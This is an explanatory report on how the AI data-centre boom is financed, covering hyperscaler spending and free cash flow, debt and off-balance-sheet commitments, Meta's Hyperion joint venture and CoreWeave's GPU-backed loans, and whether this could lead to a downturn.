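# The AI investment boom, its debt and falling model prices: the risk of a downturn

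## What is the AI investment boom, and what would make it a bubble?

The AI investment boom is the surge since 2023 in spending on the data centres, computer chips and power equipment that artificial intelligence needs. A handful of American technology companies lead it. The biggest (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are usually called hyperscalers, meaning companies that run computing on the largest scale. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects their combined capital expenditure, or capex (money spent on long-lived assets), to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. A company that spends more than it takes in has to borrow, sell new shares or run down its savings, and since 2025 borrowing has funded a growing share of the spending. Some economists think the boom is the early stage of a new industry, while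 others think it is a bubble that will end in a recession.

### Who pays whom

Money enters the industry when users pay AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the models. People buy chatbot subscriptions, and businesses pay according to how much text a model reads and writes. The developers rent computing power from hyperscalers and from neoclouds, which are smaller companies such as CoreWeave. *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story* (Diamandis, 2026) explains that neoclouds borrow money to buy Nvidia chips and rent them out.

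Hyperscalers and neoclouds pay chip makers, above all Nvidia, for graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that train and run most AI models. They also pay rent to landlords, such as property developers and infrastructure funds, which build data centres and lease them out. Sometimes the landlord is a company that exists only to own one project. In one arrangement, such a company borrows to build or buy the data centre, and a hyperscaler commits to a long lease. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, describes this arrangement as common. One firm can also cover more than one part of the chain. Alphabet, for example, owns both a cloud business and Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.

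Lenders lend to most of these companies. A loan is money that a bank or fund provides and the borrower later repays with interest. A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can trade before the borrower repays. Default is a borrower's failure to pay what it owes on time. Refinancing means paying off an old debt with a new one, at the interest rate lenders charge at that time. A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the better grades are called "investment grade".

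Credit ratings explain much of how the financing chain is arranged. The hyperscalers have investment-grade ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote a first draft in March 2026, and he judged that they could not have supported financing on this scale by themselves. By renting from a hyperscaler, they in effect use its credit as well. Data centre developers also benefit from the big companies' credit. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's finding that developers use these companies' leases to finance construction. Chip makers pay for their expansion internally, while the builders of data centres rely more and more on debt, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of ten large technology companies, summarised in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt,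 St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

Some money also flows from suppliers to their customers. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 2025 arrangement in which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to build data centres full of Nvidia chips. Chip makers also often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that their customers pledge to lenders, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese-language summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report. With such circular financing, if a chip maker invests $10 in a developer and the developer spends it on chips, the chip maker books $10 of sales although no user has paid for anything. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that deals of this kind make the underlying demand hard to gauge. They can make sense for a supplier if the customer's own sales are about to grow, but users eventually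 have to supply the money.

### What one data centre costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs $8.2 billion, a total he kept in the September 2026 draft. Such a campus draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs $2.2 billion, at about $11 million a megawatt. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add $0.4 billion. Computing equipment costs the remaining $5.6 billion, assuming that GPUs take up 70 percent of the capacity and cost about $40 million a megawatt.

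About two-thirds of the money spent on an AI data centre buys equipment, and one-third buys the building and its power supply. Equipment takes a larger share than in older data centres because the chips are expensive and packed closely together. A rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, whereas a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs can draw more than 100. Each megawatt of GPU space costs $11 million to build and about $40 million to fill with equipment.

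The equipment also loses its value soonest. A building and a substation can serve for decades, even if hotter chips force an expensive refit. A GPU can become uncompetitive within a few years as better chips arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that the equipment earns money for five years and the building and power supply for twenty. The owners must then recover $1.12 billion a year on the equipment and only $0.13 billion a year on the rest, before they pay for interest, electricity or staff. An owner who has built too early therefore can't just wait for demand to catch up, because most of the investment would lose its value in the meantime.

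The risk to lenders also depends on what they finance. Hyperscalers pay for much of the equipment with their own money, while outside lenders concentrate on buildings and power, where Van Nieuwerburgh says debt is often 70 to 80 percent of the asset's value. Those lenders have a claim on the assets that last, but they still depend on the chips, because a data centre earns rent only while a tenant finds it worth filling with new ones. Lenders to neoclouds are more exposed because their loans paid for GPUs. Banks and funds have long lent against aircraft in a similar way, but an aircraft keeps its value for much longer than a GPU.

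### Overpriced, overbuilt or over-indebted

People who call the boom a bubble may mean that AI shares cost too much, that companies are building more capacity than customers will pay for, or that borrowers will fail to repay. Definitions often mix these up. Nolan (2025) reports that the analyst Azeem Azhar defines a bubble as a period when prices and investment both rise rapidly and valuations move far from underlying prospects. In November 2025 he concluded that AI was not yet in a bubble.

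Financial economists use the word more narrowly, for prices alone. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the price of an asset as

P = F + B

where F is the fundamental value, meaning the cash the asset should bring its owner in future, marked down for delay and risk. B is the bubble, the part of the price that rests on the hope of selling to somebody else for more. Even clear-headed investors may pay for B as long as they expect it to keep growing. If they require a return of 8 percent a year, they must expect $10 of bubble today to become $10.80 next year.

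Nobody can observe F. Suppose a share is expected to pay $10 next year and investors require an annual return of 8 percent. If they expect the payment to grow by 5 percent a year forever, the share is worth 10 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about $333. If they expect 6 percent, it is worth $500. At a price of $500, an investor who expects 6 percent growth would therefore see no bubble, while one who expects 5 percent would consider a third of the price a bubble. The ECB identifies a risk when it writes that AI valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", but those expectations may still come true.

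A company's shares can be far too expensive even when its debt is safe. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the debt on Meta's balance sheet was about 4 percent of the company's market value at the end of 2025. If the shares had halved, shareholders would have lost half their money, but the debt would still have been only about 8 percent of the company's remaining value. (These figures leave out Meta's commitments that are not on its balance sheet.) Shares can fall even if every data centre is full, because a full data centre can be profitable and still earn less than investors expected. A commentary in Gulf Times gives the starker example of Nano Nuclear Energy, a start-up that investors valued at $2.3 billion when it had no revenue and no licence to operate.

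Overbuilding can also leave lenders unharmed. Capital Group's *How to spot an AI bubble* points out that several big technology companies have issued bonds at the parent-company level. If Alphabet built twice the capacity it could fill, those projects would lose money, but its bondholders would still have a claim on the cash from Google and YouTube. Capital Group is an asset manager with an interest in the matter, but the legal point is sound. This protection doesn't extend to a lender whose only claim is on one data centre.

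Debt can also go bad when computing power is scarce. A landlord might borrow to build a data centre and sign up a tenant, then wait two extra years for a grid connection, owing interest but collecting no rent. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that such shortages could raise the value of data centres already in operation, even as they hurt investors in those still waiting for hardware. A company can also fail in a good market if refinancing its debt becomes too expensive. Diamandis reports that some CoreWeave bonds had yields of 15 to 16 percent in late October 2026. A yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so it is a guide to what new borrowing would cost. A debt of $1 billion costs $80 million a year in interest at 8 percent and $150 million at 15 percent, an increase that could make a company fail even if all its chips are rented out.

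Lenders and shareholders can judge the same company very differently. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, observes that share prices have risen far beyond what debt markets imply. A lender gets back at most the loan plus interest, so lenders focus on the bad outcomes. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the share, but there is no limit on the gain. If AI has a fair chance of enormous profits and a fair chance of failure, expensive shares and nervous lenders both make sense.

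The answer may also differ between parts of the industry. Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter of its 2027 financial year is evidence of real demand. Wang and Chen are more concerned about private AI developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They conclude that, as of May 2026, the boom is a real technological revolution with some local bubbles.

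Investors in AI could lose heavily even if it proves as useful as its makers believe. Suppose the owner of the $8.2 billion campus goes bankrupt and a buyer gets it for $4 billion. The buyer can charge much lower rents and still make a profit, and users get cheaper AI, but the original owner and its lenders lose $4.2 billion. The dot-com crash similarly ruined shareholders but left lasting technology. Van Nieuwerburgh, who thinks the data centres are important and productive investments, told Columbia Business School that in big buildouts "we get overexcited and accrue too much debt", and that many of the projects then go bust.

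### From debt to lost jobs

Losses for investors are one thing and a recession is another. The pessimists' argument connects them in seven steps:

1. Companies borrow heavily to build data centres.
2. Competition and better technology push down the price of using AI.
3. Usage grows too slowly to make up for the lower prices, and income disappoints.
4. Hyperscalers and neoclouds cut their investment.
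5. Share prices fall, and borrowers who cannot refinance default on their debts.
6. Builders and suppliers lose orders, shareholders spend less and lenders grow cautious, until the whole economy shrinks.
7. Employers in many industries cut jobs.

Kuttner (2026) argues in *The Coming AI Meltdown* that much of the recent growth in output and jobs rests on an artificial stimulus from AI investment that cannot last. Van Nieuwerburgh, who is less alarmed, agrees in part. He says AI infrastructure investment made up essentially all US economic growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, and he told Columbia Business School that without data centres "we'd basically be in a recession right now". This probably overstates the economy's dependence on AI investment, because without the boom some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other uses.

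Optimists accept that companies are borrowing and that prices are falling, but they expect people to find so many new uses for cheaper AI that total income rises. If the price halves and usage triples, for example, income rises by half. Data centres would then stay full, tenants would pay their rent and lenders would be repaid. Investment could level off without a crash because AI would by then be making the rest of the economy more productive. If some projects failed anyway, the losses would fall mostly on rich companies that could bear them. Capital Group contrasts today's technology giants with those of the late 1990s, many of which had little or no cash coming in. This argument was stronger a year ago. The hyperscalers' cash flow held down their need to borrow only until 2026, as 樊 notes from the Federal Reserve's report.

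According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England accepts parts of both accounts. It thinks the boom is supporting global growth and that the financing is making the financial system more vulnerable.

This chain of events may be unlikely to end in a recession even if each step is likely. The borrowing and the price cuts have already happened, which leaves five steps. If each had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The 80 percent is invented for illustration. Even if one of the steps doesn't happen, investment could still fall for reasons unrelated to the price of AI, such as a power shortage or higher interest rates. The ECB reports that major central banks have already been tightening policy in response to higher inflation.

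## How much are the companies spending and borrowing?

The companies are borrowing because their spending has outgrown their cash. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024. Stefan Hepp, in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, puts the total including Oracle at about $380 billion for 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts it at more than $800 billion for 2026. Amazon alone spent $128 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

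In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion, and by July they had raised that to between $720 billion and $745 billion. The total has since fallen slightly, mainly because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion when other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The final total could still be higher. 董 calculates in a Chinese-language analysis, *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, that Amazon's plan leaves only about $48 billion for the last quarter, 37 percent less than it spent in the previous quarter. Yet Amazon's chief executive says that customers want more computing power than the company can supply.

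The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion together, while *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. Before Amazon's October results, investors expected it to spend $320 billion to $375 billion in 2027, more than all four companies combined spent in 2024.

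### Three of the four now spend more cash than they bring in

Free cash flow, the cash from a company's operations minus its capex, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the quarter that ended in September 2026.

| Company | Capex in the quarter | Free cash flow in the quarter | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
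| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Together | $210.2 billion | −$26.1 billion | $720–740 billion |

The capex figures for Amazon and Microsoft include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. A new finance lease adds to these figures but uses no cash at the start, so free cash flow can look better than the full spending would suggest.

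A single quarter's figures can also be misleading. Alphabet's free cash flow was lower because it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of TPUs, its own AI chips, to sell to customers. Without the fine, it would still have been about −$3.9 billion. Late deliveries raised Microsoft's free cash flow, because the company spent about $5 billion less than it had planned. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together had free cash flow of $62.4 billion. The twelve-month total had been $150.6 billion three months earlier and $209.1 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count.

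The change is easiest to follow at Amazon. The table combines figures from Amazon's results for 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 with figures from Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Capex is capital spending minus incentives and proceeds from equipment sales.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
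| December 2024 | $115.9 billion | $77.7 billion | $38.2 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's business did well in the year to September 2026. Its cash from operations grew by 29 percent, and for the last quarter of that period Amazon (2026) reported the highest operating margin in its history. But its net capex grew by 82 percent over the same year.

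Accounting spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, so a company can report record profits while it runs short of cash. Alphabet assumes servers last six years. If it buys $6 billion of servers, its cash falls by $6 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $1 billion a year. Most of the cost of today's chips will reduce profits in later years, whether or not customers want the computing power then.

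The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will, as a group, have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029, according to 王.

### Debt is filling the gap

Amazon took on $115.1 billion of new long-term debt in the first nine months of 2026. Its total long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion, and its cash fell from $86.8 billion to $55.8 billion. Its quarterly interest bill rose from $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion in a year. These figures exclude an $8 billion arrangement to buy Nvidia chips through a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that can borrow in its own name.

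The other hyperscalers have also been borrowing more through bonds. According to Chicago Booth, as a group they issued an average of about $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, about $120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, measures borrowing by a wider set of companies. Its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 has a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", and Lichtenberg notes that none of the five previous editions had one. The Fed found that debt issuance had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The same kind of borrowing made up about 31 percent of investment-grade debt issued by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. (The $680 billion also includes riskier debt, so the 31 percent describes only part of it.)

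The Fed calls this "advanced computing" debt. The term describes the infrastructure the debt pays for, and a data centre built for AI can also run ordinary cloud services. The debt includes corporate bonds, loans to single projects and securities backed by pools of assets.

EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Fed's count includes Rule 144A sales, in which companies sell unregistered bonds to large institutions. The count excludes Section 4(a)(2) private placements, which borrowers negotiate directly with a few investors.

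Other estimates are lower mainly because they cover fewer borrowers. EconoTimes puts bonds issued in 2026 by the five hyperscalers alone at $228 billion to $296 billion. Adding other investment-grade borrowers brings the estimate to about $368 billion, and adding riskier "high-yield" debt brings it to $570 billion to $680 billion. On these numbers, the five hyperscalers account for less than half of the total.

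The Fed also estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public advanced-computing debt is outstanding. If the $680 billion all dates from 2026 and borrowers have repaid little of it, about 60 percent of the outstanding debt is less than a year old. Few of these borrowers have had to refinance in a bad market. The total debt is larger because investment funds have also made big private loans that the Fed finds hard to measure.

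### Three trillion dollars of promises

Companies can also commit themselves to large payments without recording a debt. The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $3 trillion of these off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026. More than $1 trillion of that is for leases that the companies have signed but that have not begun. The other $2 trillion or more is in take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, and residual value guarantees, which are promises to cover the shortfall if an asset sells for less than an agreed amount.

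The Fed warns that these sums are "not directly comparable" with debt because they are undiscounted, meaning that they count payments due years from now in full. If a company signs a lease costing $1 billion a year for 15 years, the undiscounted total is $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6 percent the payments are worth only about $9.7 billion today. A company that borrows $9.7 billion by selling bonds records a debt of about that amount, which leaves out the interest it will pay later.

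The $3 trillion is also a maximum. A guarantee costs nothing unless something goes wrong, and two promises can cover the same building. Meta, for example, has agreed to rent a campus in Louisiana and has also guaranteed the buildings' value when the lease ends. The total may also count the same demand twice. If Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders memory to put in them, both orders can be included.

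Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the figure from the seven companies' filings, with help from Anthropic's Claude. The newsletter arrived at $3.18 trillion:

- $1.14 trillion of leases that have not begun, including $329.1 billion at Microsoft.
- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, including $707 billion at Alphabet and $279 billion at Nvidia.
- $115 billion of guarantees for other companies, or about 4 percent of the total.

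The total closely matches the Fed's, although the Fed hasn't published its own breakdown by company. Some of the money has little to do with AI, since Alphabet's contracts include content as well as supplies and energy. The guarantees have grown since June. In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, which would raise their share to about 7 percent.

The small share of guarantees is only partly reassuring. The seven companies have promised fairly little to cover other firms' failures, and they may never have to pay out on those guarantees. But they owe the rent on their own leases even if their customers disappear. They should therefore expect to pay most of the $3 trillion, although the amount is smaller in today's money.

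### Why the totals differ

Hepp counts about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of loans to data centres and other projects, and $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities. He adds about $200 billion of private credit, which he calls his own estimate, and $35 billion that specialist computing companies have borrowed against GPUs and other assets. These debts total about $1.07 trillion if none of them overlap.

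That is close to the Fed's $1.1 trillion, partly by coincidence. Hepp includes private credit, which the Fed leaves out, but counts only the hyperscalers' corporate bonds, while the Fed also counts other companies' bonds. Neither total includes leases that have not begun.

S&P counted those leases separately and found about $675 billion at the hyperscalers. The Fed's figure of more than $1 trillion also includes Broadcom and Nvidia. Some of the remaining gap may be due to timing, since these commitments have been growing fast and Chicago Booth gives no date for S&P's count.

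The Bank of England's estimate, just over $4 trillion, is the largest because it combines the hyperscalers' debt with their commitments. The Fed's figures also add up to about $4 trillion. Fed Governor Michael Barr expects the seven companies' ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026, although EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already done so by June. The companies also have more than $3 trillion of commitments. However, the two central banks cover different companies, and the Fed total mixes debt with undiscounted commitments.

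| Count | Whose obligations | Date | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, new debt | All advanced-computing borrowers | To October 2026 | Public deals and Rule 144A sales | Over $680 billion |
| Fed, outstanding debt | All advanced-computing borrowers | October 2026 | Public debt | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Fed, commitments | Seven technology companies | Mid-2026 | Leases not begun, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
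| Hepp, for Chicago Booth | Hyperscalers, data-centre projects and specialist computing companies | 2026 | Bonds, project loans, asset-backed debt, private credit | About $1.07 trillion |
| S&P | Hyperscalers | Not stated | Leases not begun | About $675 billion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers | 2026 | Debt and commitments | Just over $4 trillion |

### Strong companies and weaker borrowers

The largest companies can easily pay what they owe today. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September, almost as much as its long-term debt. In the latest quarter, its operating profit was about 16 times its interest bill. If its free cash flow stayed at −$33.5 billion a quarter for another year and it borrowed to cover the whole shortfall, its long-term debt would reach about $307 billion, still less than two years of cash from operations. Hepp also concludes that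 the hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty. 樊 reports the Fed's finding that debt across American business as a whole has continued to fall slowly relative to the economy, though it remains high by historical standards.

Some of the companies' profits come from increases in the value of their investments in other companies. Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 was $62.6 billion, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Such gains would turn into losses if AI companies lost value. Alphabet's net income fell by about 25 percent in the third quarter, largely because its shareholdings had lost value. Operating profit and cash from operations are better guides to whether a company can pay its debts.

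Comparing debt with cash also leaves out commitments to future spending, which make it harder for a company to stop building. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations. Its operations brought in about $42 billion of cash that quarter, and at that rate the purchase commitments alone equal more than five years of operating cash. If they cover the same kinds of contract as the $707 billion that Cape Fear Advisors counted in June, they grew by $217 billion in three months. Some of these purchases, such as parts for chips that Alphabet sells, will pay for themselves, but the company has less freedom to cut spending than you would expect from its modest debt.

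Oracle has the same kinds of commitments but much smaller profits to pay them from. CoreWeave and the other neoclouds are financially weaker still. Specialist computing companies have borrowed $35 billion against GPUs and other assets, only about 3 percent of Hepp's total, so their defaults alone would be a small part of the problem. But they have ties to much larger companies; in September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until early 2032. The Fed warns that the largest technology companies "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn" through connections like this.

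Losses could also spread in the other direction. Amazon or Microsoft could protect its own finances by signing fewer new leases and renting less from neoclouds, but that would reduce the income of developers and neoclouds just as they needed to refinance. The Bank of England says weaker borrowers already face higher refinancing costs.

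## How do the deals that keep debt off the books work?

A company can get a data centre without recording the cost as debt if somebody else borrows the money to build it. To assure the lenders that they will be repaid, the company promises to pay rent, to cover certain losses, or both. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", because the promises work much like debt but mostly stay out of the company's accounts. Meta used such a deal for a campus in Louisiana, and Anthropic used one for chips. CoreWeave's loans are slightly different because CoreWeave itself owes the money, and its customers get computing power without borrowing for it.

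### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion, a data-centre campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will have a capacity of about 2 gigawatts, ten times that of the $8.2 billion campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example. The budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips. This works out to roughly $13 million a megawatt, which matches Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for building and power alone.

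Meta owned the whole project until October 2025. It then put the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture and sold 80 percent of the venture to funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm. (Private credit means loans that are made by non-banks, such as investment funds, and are not publicly traded.) Meta (2025) announced that the funds had put about $7 billion in cash into the venture, which had paid Meta about $3 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of the stake at only $2.5 billion. Borrowing probably supplied the rest of the $7 billion, since Meta said debt would fund part of Blue Owl's capital.

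A special purpose vehicle called Beignet borrowed the money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds, which mature in 2049 and were priced to yield 6.58 percent a year. That debt is about 90 percent of the project's value of roughly $30 billion, so if the campus lost more than a tenth of that value, it would be worth less than Beignet owes.

Meta is the only tenant. The plan is for five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, but Meta can give up all or part of the campus at the end of any lease. Its rent starts on 1 June 2029 even if construction is late, although it would get credits later. Meta also pays any construction costs above 105 percent of the budget. The rent and construction cost terms come from *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 based on an S&P report.

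The first four years of rent total about $12.3 billion, less than half of the debt, so the lenders needed protection in case Meta left early. Meta gave them a residual value guarantee. If it leaves, the venture offers the empty part of the campus for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. For the whole campus, that minimum starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If it had fallen to $20 billion when Meta left, and the best offer was $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

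The guarantee covers the first 16 years, which include the possible exits in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045. Lenders entered a bidding war for the deal because of the guarantee, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

### Why Meta records no debt

Beignet's bonds, Meta's future rent and the guarantee could each count as Meta's debt. US accounting rules let Meta leave out all three, for different reasons.

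A company has to include a vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results. Meta manages the construction and the property, but says it lacks that power because the most important decisions are about finding new tenants or buyers for the campus, and it does not control those decisions. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but called the judgement "especially challenging" to audit. EY listed it as a critical audit matter, which is a warning that the decision was close.

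Meta can leave the rent out of its accounts for now because companies record a lease only when it begins. In 2029 it will have to record the first four years, but it can leave out each renewal until it is "reasonably certain" to renew. It can also leave out the guarantee unless a payment is "probable", according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

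The two tests can miss a cost that is almost sure to arise. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Meta will renew and a 40 percent chance that it will leave and owe money under the guarantee. Renewal is not reasonably certain and a guarantee payment is not probable, so Meta records neither, even though it will have to pay one or the other.

Van Nieuwerburgh says that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise. This is slightly too strong, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for more than the minimum. S&P expects that it would, and adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an independent appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. That argument depends on the appraisal still being right in 2033 or later, when Meta might leave because the whole industry had built too much.

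S&P also relied on Meta's backing when it rated Beignet's bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. The Information reports that S&P's analysts thought the project was fairly risky and saw the guarantee as one of the things reducing that risk. S&P thus counts the guarantee in the lenders' favor but doesn't count it against Meta. Both can be reasonable, since a promise that Meta will probably never have to keep can still protect lenders in the worst case. But investors who look only at Meta's reported debt will miss a guarantee that Beignet's lenders rely on.

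Moody's, S&P's main rival, is less comfortable. One of its analysts told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction", and the agency has said it may count such promises as part of a company's debt.

### What Meta gets for the higher interest

Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet pays at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta would have, and in a talk that Markus' Academy summarised in *Data Centers*, he put the gap at 1.2 points. One point on $27.3 billion of bonds is $273 million a year at first, and the amount shrinks as Beignet repays them. He puts the total extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta will pay for it through higher rent.

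In return, Meta reports less debt, which helps its credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the effect on the share price matters more. Investors pay more for each dollar of profit at a software company than at a company that owns a lot of infrastructure, so Meta gains if it continues to look like a software company. The extra $5 billion is about a third of 1 percent of Meta's market value at the end of 2025, which was roughly $1.5 trillion, so even a small effect on the share price would cover it.

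It's hard to know whether this effect exists. Meta discloses the deal in its annual report and puts its maximum exposure at $45.95 billion. IFR's columnist argues that Meta had little need to hide borrowing and that EY's warning drew attention to the deal. He also thinks Meta paid too much. The bonds rose by about 10 points when trading began, giving buyers a gain of about $2.7 billion that Meta might have saved with a lower interest rate.

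Meta's freedom to leave is a more certain benefit. It can give up part of the campus after four years if new chips need a different kind of building, or if it needs less computing power than it expected. An ordinary 20-year lease would have required it to pay rent until 2049.

### How safe are Hyperion's lenders?

Lenders measure a project's safety margin with the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. At Hyperion it is 1.12, a figure that Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, takes from Van Nieuwerburgh. For every $100 due, the project should have $112. The fall in cash that would use up the cushion is

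1 − 1/1.12 = 0.107, or about 11 percent.

Meta's first leases bring in about $3.1 billion a year. If all of that were available for the debt, the payments would be about $2.75 billion, leaving about $330 million.

Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, calls this margin "wafer-thin". But it is safer than it would be for a hotel, whose income changes every night, because Meta owes the same rent whether its chips are busy or idle. A fall in demand for AI would therefore not reduce the project's cash during a lease. Lenders have accepted similar margins elsewhere. A rating announcement published by Business Wire in May 2026 gives an average ratio of 1.14 for another leased project.

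That project is safer in one respect, because its existing leases are long enough to repay the debt. Hyperion's lenders need Meta either to renew its leases several times or to pay what it owes when it leaves. If Meta gave up buildings that supplied a fifth of the rent, the ratio would fall to about 0.9. The lenders would then depend on the sale of those buildings and on the guarantee.

The guarantee protects them against a fall in the value of the campus only if Meta can pay. For now, the risk that it can't looks small. Meta's operations brought in about $33 billion of cash in the quarter to September 2026, more than the largest possible payment under the guarantee. Most of that cash comes from advertising, so Meta could probably still pay if its AI projects failed.

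Lenders who want to spread their risk may still hold several loans that depend on Meta. Meta also owns 20 percent of a venture building a campus in El Paso, Texas, for which a vehicle called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion. Schmedders notes that when S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative, it did the same for both vehicles.

### CoreWeave's loans against chips

CoreWeave's lenders finance GPUs rather than buildings. They usually agree to lend up to a fixed amount, and CoreWeave draws the money in stages as it buys equipment for particular customers. If CoreWeave fails to repay, the lenders can take the GPUs.

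The customers' contracts matter at least as much as the chips. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined seven of the loan agreements and found that in each deal, the customers' payments go into a separate account and repay that deal's loan first. CoreWeave says such loans can cover 70 to 100 percent of the capital cost.

Lenders advance more money against contracts with stronger customers. In one loan, they lend 90 percent against contracts reported to be Microsoft's and 75 percent against those reported to be OpenAI's (Cape Fear Advisors, *CoreWeave*, 2026). Contracts reported to be with Meta supported an $8.5 billion loan in March 2026 that earned an investment-grade rating, although CoreWeave as a whole is a much riskier borrower. In December CoreWeave set terms for another loan, of $4.3 billion over six years, to buy equipment for Meta's use (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave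 Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*, 2026).

A deal with a financially strong customer still carries risk. Customers have to pay only if CoreWeave delivers, so a late data centre could interrupt its income even if Meta or Microsoft had plenty of money. CoreWeave also depends on very few customers. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, Schmedders notes.

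Some of the loans also last longer than the contracts. In August 2026 CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, backed by contracts that average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal yearly amounts, it would still owe $1.04 billion when the average contract ended. It would have to earn that money, plus interest, by renting out three-year-old chips at whatever price customers would then pay. Hepp writes for Chicago Booth that nobody yet knows what a used GPU is worth.

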